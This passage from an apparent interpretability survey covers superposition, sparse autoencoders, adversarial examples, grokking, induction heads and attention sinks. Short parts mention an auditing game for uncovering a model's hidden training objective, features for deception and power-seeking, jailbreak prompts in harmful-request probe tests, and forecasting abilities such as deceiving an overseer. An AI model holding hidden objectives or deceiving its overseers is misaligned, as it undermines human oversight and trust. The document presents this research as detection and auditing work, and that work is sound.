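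A toy model like this is good evidence that superposition can happen and of why it does. Ordinary training produced the overlapping code without anyone designing it. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could check their explanation precisely. The toy model cannot show how common superposition is in a large network, where nobody has a list of the features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise.

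The toy model also assumes that features are numerous and sparse and correspond to straight directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Real features may not all fit this description. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures. This interpretation is disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features sharing a layer's limited space could also form a circle.

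Evidence for superposition in trained models is suggestive. In one study described in the survey, single neurons in the early layers of language models responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition should produce this pattern, but the study did not show that the models had more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition, if a network's features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with its neurons.

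Researchers still use toy models to work out theory. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) starts from the same equations and distinguishes networks that store only some of their features in overlapping directions from those that store all of them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used small networks to study a related problem, interference in a network's weights. They think this interference is a central obstacle to moving from explaining one answer to explaining how a model works in general.

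### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover a network's overlapping feature directions from its activations alone, without being told what to look for. Its first layer turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, using a learned linear map followed by a ReLU. Its second layer rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ plus a constant:

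x̂ = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by using tiny strengths and very long directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a simpler form of this loss on small language models and described the goal as taking features out of superposition.

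The pentagon shows why this can work and how it can go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five arrows and receives the short arrow that features 1 and 3 produced together. It could explain that arrow as features 1 and 3 at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ, or as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ. Both fit perfectly, but the penalty is lower for feature 2, even though features 1 and 3 produced the arrow. The simpler explanation is usually right only because features seldom occur together.

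At first, researchers doubted that the method would work on models of a useful size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left almost 12 million that did.

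Many of these features were more abstract than anything researchers had found in single neurons. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, since a model needs to represent lying in some way to understand a story about a liar. They also found it easier to show that a concept was present when its feature was strongly active than to show that the feature responded whenever the concept appeared.

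Templeton and colleagues based their approach on the superposition hypothesis and cited the toy-model paper for the reasoning behind it. Other researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find the "persona" features associated with emergent misalignment.

Safety researchers want to use such a tool to discover things about a model that its behaviour does not reveal. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues tried this in 2025 with an auditing game, where the task was to uncover a hidden objective that a model had acquired in training. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed the best technique for this kind of work. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had been a good baseline in the game, and concluded that people can learn more about training data without looking inside a model than researchers had realised.

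This makes the audit weaker evidence that the research improved how people test models, because a simpler method, searching the training data, could do some of the same work. But that search requires access to the training data, while an autoencoder requires access to the model's activations.

### Simple methods that worked better

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not. They tested this on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to generalise better, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

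They trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 as it read 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts drawn mostly from other datasets. The test prompts used different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and included harmless requests that looked harmful. The ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of prompt and worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though the remaining gap was generally small.

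This may be because the autoencoders lost relevant information. Linear probes trained on their reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activations. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the dataset. In an early version, all the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers noticed this because of a feature that seemed to respond to question marks, and they then cleaned the data. The linear probe benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, other researchers found that simpler methods can also detect such patterns.

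Smith and colleagues based their wider conclusion on this experiment and on other groups' poor results with autoencoders for steering a model's behaviour and for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. DeepMind gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority, and the team suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They still considered autoencoders useful for exploring puzzling behaviour when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

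*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes another group having the same experience. The researchers wanted the autoencoders to outperform other methods, but promising early results disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Marks objected to the DeepMind experiment on the grounds that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because a concept such as harmful intent need not depend on just a few of a model's features. A DeepMind researcher replied that a large performance gap was still a bad sign, since it suggested that the autoencoder had not found the concepts that mattered for an important task. Marks's point weakens the experiment as a test of whether autoencoders find real features, but it does little to show that they are a practical tool for detecting harmful prompts, since the linear probe did that better and with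 less compute.

They also disagreed about what the tool is for. Marks thought that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lay in finding problems nobody had anticipated, and that more of it lay in controlling how a model reaches an answer when no dataset isolates the unwanted part of that process. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations from short biographies, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thought the method could help with harder cases where no such shortcut exists.

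### Evidence from 2026

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a list of a large model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find rare, dangerous features. The experiment also shows that toy models can be used to test tools as well as explanations.

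The researchers then went back to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values. A higher score is better on each of these measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
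| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Scores like these can't prove that an autoencoder has found a model's own features. But the "partly random" autoencoders could still learn a good deal. One of the restricted versions could adjust each direction as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The adjusted direction could then have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size for one of the models tested.

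Learned features did outperform random ones on a different task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a language model's activations to match mathematical statements in one proof language with the same statements in another. Autoencoder features worked better than the raw activations when rare features were given more weight. A random dictionary of the same size, with the same weighting, did worse than the raw activations on every task. Without the weighting, the learned features also did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

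Recent results on steering are more favourable to sparse autoencoders. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that well-written prompts were the most reliable way to make a model discuss or avoid a topic, and that sparse autoencoders lagged behind other methods both at this and at detecting concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this, finding that autoencoders with properly selected and labelled features performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that partly suppressing autoencoder features gave more precise control over individual concepts than the same kind of intervention on the original model.

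Sparse autoencoders therefore look more useful in late 2026 than the first negative results suggested, at least for people who choose features carefully. Their original, more ambitious purpose was to produce a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, so that an auditor could check it for anything dangerous. None of the favourable results comes close to providing such a list.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

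Superposition in the toy model may also explain adversarial examples, the anomaly that Szegedy had set aside. Without superposition, the output for a feature depends only on that feature, but with superposition it also depends slightly on every feature that overlaps with it. An attacker can change each overlapping feature a little, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, changing each by 0.05 moves the target by 0.5. This is similar to Goodfellow's argument about many small pixel changes, except that here the small weights are a by-product of storing too many features.

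Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks that changed an input by at most a tenth of the average input size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it correlated closely with the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much this explained about real networks, because there were good theories of adversarial examples that did not involve superposition.

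Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. They trained 30 small networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied the sparsity to control how much superposition formed. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, but vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. They then trained similar networks adversarially and found that these stored fewer features per dimension. This fits the loss of accuracy that robust image networks usually suffer, since a network with less superposition has room for fewer features.

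*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Shi et al., 2025) reports that attacks found by following gradients in small classifiers pointed almost exactly where the interference theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The experiments also suggest why one altered image can fool several networks. As correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

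In large networks the evidence is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image network, trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are easier to reconstruct when they contain fewer features. Shi and colleagues reply that other differences between the networks could affect the reconstruction, and that nobody has ruled them out. They also cite Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features another way and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

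Superposition can therefore cause adversarial vulnerability in small networks, but how much it contributes in large ones is unknown. Nakkiran's black-and-white images suggest that it is not the only cause, because with those images the network became vulnerable when it learned to fit wrong labels. A direct test would change the amount of superposition in a large network and measure how easy the network was to attack. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition in their toy models by adjusting the sparsity of the data, but they had no way to do so in ResNet18.

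## Small-model training runs: grokking and sudden changes in ability

Researchers studying superposition mostly examined what a small network contains after training. Small networks are also good for studying training itself, because researchers can save a copy at every stage and repeat the run under different conditions. The best-known anomaly from such work is grokking, a long delay between a perfect training score and good test performance.

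### An experiment left running

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorised the sums and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), the pair then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

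Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the effect in *Grokking*, using tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps (parameter updates). Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

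Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. Near that limit in one task, reducing the share of the table used for training by one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together.

Power and colleagues also tested several ways to improve generalisation. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero, worked best, more than halving the data needed compared with most other methods. But the run with the million-step delay used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can come. An explanation of grokking based on weight decay therefore does not easily account for this run, which is the most famous example.

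### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it could add nearly all the others.

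The network treats each number as an angle. For a fixed frequency w, a multiple of 2π/113, it adds a and b in three stages:

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
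3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns, which happens here only for the correct c.

The same method can add 3 and 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. Let w be a fifth of a turn, or 72°. Then 3 becomes 216°, with a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588, and 4 becomes 288°, with a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of −0.951. The identities give

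cos(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The possible answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2. The calculation needs no separate step to subtract 5 from 7, because angles repeat after every full turn.

With 113 possible answers, a single wave at the lowest frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores from five higher frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the lowest. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

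Many explanations would loosely fit a network's weights, so the checks matter as much as the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding, the attention and the neurons' activations all repeated at regular intervals as the input numbers changed. They also showed that the matrix connecting the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula using a single frequency.

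The strongest evidence came from removing parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the other parts had been slightly harmful noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

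In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that, of all learned algorithms, he was most confident that this one was really there. A team at MIT later found that small networks that grok the task sometimes learn a different algorithm instead of this "clock" method (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are computed from a network's internal workings and change smoothly before its behaviour does. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output. It rises as the network comes to depend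 on the general method for sums it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network developed the general method over thousands of epochs, but test performance did not improve because memorised answers were still interfering with the output. Test performance jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

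This explains the jump well but can't yet be used to warn of it, because computing either measure at epoch 2,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues also said that they could not predict when the jump would come, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures applied only to small networks on one task.

### Why the network changes its method

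The phases leave open why training should replace a method that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answered this with an argument about cost. With weight decay, training minimises

loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of all squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that answers every training example correctly can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident. That takes larger output scores, which normally require larger parameters, and the second term penalises those. Training therefore favours whichever circuit (a part of the network that carries out one method) produces large scores from small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

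A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store something for every example, while a circuit that adds can stay the same. As an invented example, suppose that memorising needs 0.05 units of squared parameters per example and adding needs 90 units in total. Adding is then more efficient once the dataset exceeds 1,800 examples. Doubling the weight decay strength α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so this critical dataset size doesn't change. Grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise it would generalise from the start.

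Varma and colleagues used this argument to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One was ungrokking. If a network that has learned to add continues training on a small part of its old data, below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient method and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In their experiments, test accuracy did fall from 100% to nearly zero as the researchers reduced the dataset past a sharp boundary, and the strength of the weight decay barely affected where that boundary lay. The researchers had only removed examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material.

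The other prediction was semi-grokking, a late improvement that stops partway because the two circuits are about equally efficient. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six clearly showed it, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the effect was rare and the theory did not strictly require it. One circuit could also have dominated completely.

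Successful predictions like these are unusual in research on deep learning phenomena, where most explanations come after the fact. The account is incomplete because Power and colleagues' most dramatic run had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), and Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself supplies a weaker pressure of the same kind. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. The paper suggests that grokking may be possible in any model whose fitting is guided by both error and complexity.

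### A jump in ordinary language models

Language models show a sudden change under much more normal conditions than grokking experiments, which repeat tiny datasets thousands of times. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

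Over the same period, the training loss showed a small bump and attention heads called induction heads appeared. Suppose that the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book has already mentioned "Dursley" and that the text has just reached "Durs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Durs" and makes that token more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies the identity of the previous token into each token's residual stream. Induction heads also cause mistakes. As they formed, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

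Timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues interfered with the mechanism. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads because it has no earlier layer to do the copying. They therefore changed the keys that attention heads use to find relevant tokens:

new key for a token = s × its own key + (1 − s) × the key of the token before it

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small trained models, by contrast, greatly reduced their in-context learning.

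The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large training run and did no removal experiments on their full-scale models. Another change in the same period could therefore have contributed. Later studies used smaller, more controlled settings. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found that the sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

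Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models with no MLPs. Nanda told The Inside View that the heads appeared in essentially every model anyone had checked, including one with 70 billion parameters. This is one of the clearest cases of a toy model revealing something that large models also contain.

### From explanation to warning

These sudden changes matter for safety because a dangerous ability could appear just as abruptly. A developer may test a model halfway through training and find nothing, yet the finished model may still have the ability. If the mechanism behind an ability forms before the behaviour appears, measuring that mechanism could give early warning.

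Some newer measures don't require researchers to dissect the finished network first. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes measures that reveal hidden progress on several grokking tasks without analysis of the task, though they are harder to interpret than Nanda's. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) looks for early signs of grokking in how the loss changes around a network's current parameters, also on small artificial tasks.

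A useful warning must come early and seldom be false, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested for both. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and raised an alarm in each run when the head that copies the previous token began to form. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the runs acquired the ability to continue repeated sequences. The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically begun.

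Howe then held the rule fixed and applied it to new runs, forecasting that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs in a new artificial language. The alarm did not go off in runs where Howe had made the ability impossible to learn. But in a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, it went off in all 10 such runs. Requiring a second, behavioural sign removed those false alarms.

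The fixed delay also failed, because halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, since the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the jump. With this rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would forecast the ability at around step 5,950.

Large models show the same order of events. In OLMo-2, an openly released language model, the copying head was present after 1 billion training tokens, but the ability was not. The ability had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. Predicting an ability this way requires knowing which ability to expect and which part of the network forms before it. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry safety researchers, such as deceiving an overseer.

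No developer is publicly known to use such a warning. Barez and colleagues found no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measure leaves its acceptable range and then checks the result. Nearly all the evidence they reviewed was retrospective, with researchers analysing a finished mechanism and then looking for it in saved checkpoints.

Researchers can also forecast a model's abilities without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning small models on a task to predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Internal measures would have to outperform such methods to change what developers do.

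So far, the main benefit of studying grokking has been an unusually complete explanation of it. This research also helped develop a research tool, progress measures. Nanda and colleagues took the concept from Boaz Barak and others, whose 2022 work on a different toy problem had already found hidden progress behind a sudden jump in ability. Nanda and colleagues then derived such measures by reverse engineering a trained network.

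### Whether grokking happens in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is mostly a laboratory effect. Attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had failed by 2025, and the effect weakens as datasets grow. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, did produce grokking with images, language and molecules, but only by starting the networks with greatly enlarged parameters, as Jeffares and van der Schaar point out. Liu and colleagues could also eliminate grokking on arithmetic tasks, which suggests that grokking depends heavily on how researchers set up training.

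Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the curve's striking shape often comes from the choice of metric. Other researchers have made the same criticism of reports of sudden abilities in language models generally. Accuracy doesn't change when the correct answer rises from a model's 50th choice to its second, but the loss does, and loss curves are often less dramatic. The choice of metric cannot explain the delay, however. In the original division experiment, the loss on unseen examples rose until about step 100,000 before its final fall, and in Nanda's network the test loss also dropped suddenly.

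In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the strongest claim that grokking occurs in real training. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that saw most of its training text only once. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and matched groups of such passages with similar benchmark questions. In the examples they show, benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matched passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking, and say that the familiar kind, where most of the data follows the same pattern at the same time, cannot be found in this setting.

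OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends an input to a few of its many subnetworks. After memorisation, related passages began to take more similar routes through these subnetworks. Both the similarity of the routes and how smoothly each route ran from layer to layer had absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with benchmark accuracy. Training loss tracked accuracy much less reliably.

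These results show less than the word "grokking" suggests. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself produces some of the sharp rise within each group. The training loss and the benchmarks also measure different skills, whereas Power and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same operation, using different cells of the same table. The high correlations come from fewer than ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

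The study does support a weaker claim, that a model's internal organisation and its performance on some tasks can keep improving after its loss on related text has stopped falling. Barez and colleagues cite similar patterns in other studies, including one in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved quickly. They add that nobody has shown whether the quantitative results from grokking, such as a critical dataset size, carry over to large-scale pretraining.

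This objection applies less to induction heads, because they appeared during ordinary training in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied. They are a more realistic test case than modular addition for a developer hoping to detect new abilities early.

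## Measurements inside trained language models: attention sinks and massive activations

Researchers first found induction heads in very small transformers. They found the next two anomalies in full-sized language models, when they measured the models' internal values and saw that a few were far larger than the rest.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks are common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found strong ones in about 80% of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B. Sinks are odd because attention is supposed to fetch relevant information, and the first token is often just a marker that begins every text.

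The likely cause is the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token holds anything useful for that head. For example, if the first token has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the first token gets 148/158 of the attention, or about 94%, because e⁵ is about 148. Each of the others gets about 0.6%. If the first token's value vector (the information a head copies from a token) is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the first token is removed, each of the other ten gets 10%, about sixteen times as much as before, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream even though none of them is relevant.

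Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens in Llama 3 8B. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters in which attention weights each token separately, without the softmax that forces the weights to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in these models, which is good evidence that the softmax is at least part of the cause.

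### A chatbot that failed when it forgot the first word

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe running into sinks while trying to limit the memory that chatbots use in long conversations. A chatbot normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the store grows with the conversation. When the researchers kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, the models failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the store.

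They measured the damage in perplexity, which is the constant e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that a model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. They tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
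| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the model was relying on the position of these tokens rather than their meaning. Keeping the first four tokens permanently let several families of models process 4 million tokens without breaking down. The method was also up to 22.2 times faster than the reliable alternative, which recomputes the recent tokens for each new one. It does not give a model a longer memory, because the model still cannot use anything that has left the store.

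Xiao and colleagues then trained small models with a special token at the start of every example to serve as the sink. These models needed only that one token to stay stable, whereas ordinary models needed several. The researchers also tried a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (1 + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

With this formula, ten tokens with scores of −5 receive about 6% of the attention in total, and the remaining 94% is not assigned to any token. The formula worked less well than the special token, since the model still relied on several of the first tokens.

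Xiao and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink", but Barbero and colleagues point to papers from 2019 that had already described the effect as "null attention" or a "no-op". Someone else had also proposed the modified softmax. The effect would probably have become well known without Xiao and colleagues' paper, because anyone who tried to save memory by dropping the oldest tokens would have seen the same collapse. The earlier papers had not led to the fix, which researchers found quickly once they ran into the collapse in practice.

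### Four numbers that a model cannot do without

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a second anomaly on many of the same tokens. They ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B and examined about 40,000 residual stream activations at each layer. The median size was about 0.2, but up to four activations were far larger, and the largest was over 2,600. They called an activation massive if it was larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

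Massive activations always appeared in the same two channels (positions in the residual stream's vector), and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly after the second layer and stayed almost constant until near the end of the network.

To find out whether these numbers mattered, the researchers changed them while the model was running. Setting the four massive activations to zero made perplexity too large to compute and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting four activations of ordinary size to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their average values over other texts also did no harm, so they carried no information about the particular text. The model used them as constants, as if they were parameters.

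Sun and colleagues drew this conclusion from two Llama 2 models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more and found that it did not hold for all of them. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text include these:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
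| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Even two sizes of Gemma 3 gave opposite results, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. An explanation based on one family of models can be correct and still not apply to the next, which matters for anyone who hopes to use such findings in a safety audit.

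### How the spikes produce sinks

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, which raises the question of whether one causes the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations, which it calls spikes, through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, add the huge values to the residual stream. The values persist because later blocks only add to the stream, and those in the middle of the network add nothing large enough to cancel them. Near the end, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the stream to normal.

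The early MLPs can produce such large values because they multiply two projections of their input together. For a spike channel, the output is roughly

λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's rescaled vector, s is a trigger direction and λ is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along s makes the output four times as large. The first token reaches this direction because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text, and this transformation moves it towards s. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the items in the vocabulary produced spikes when the researchers put them first.

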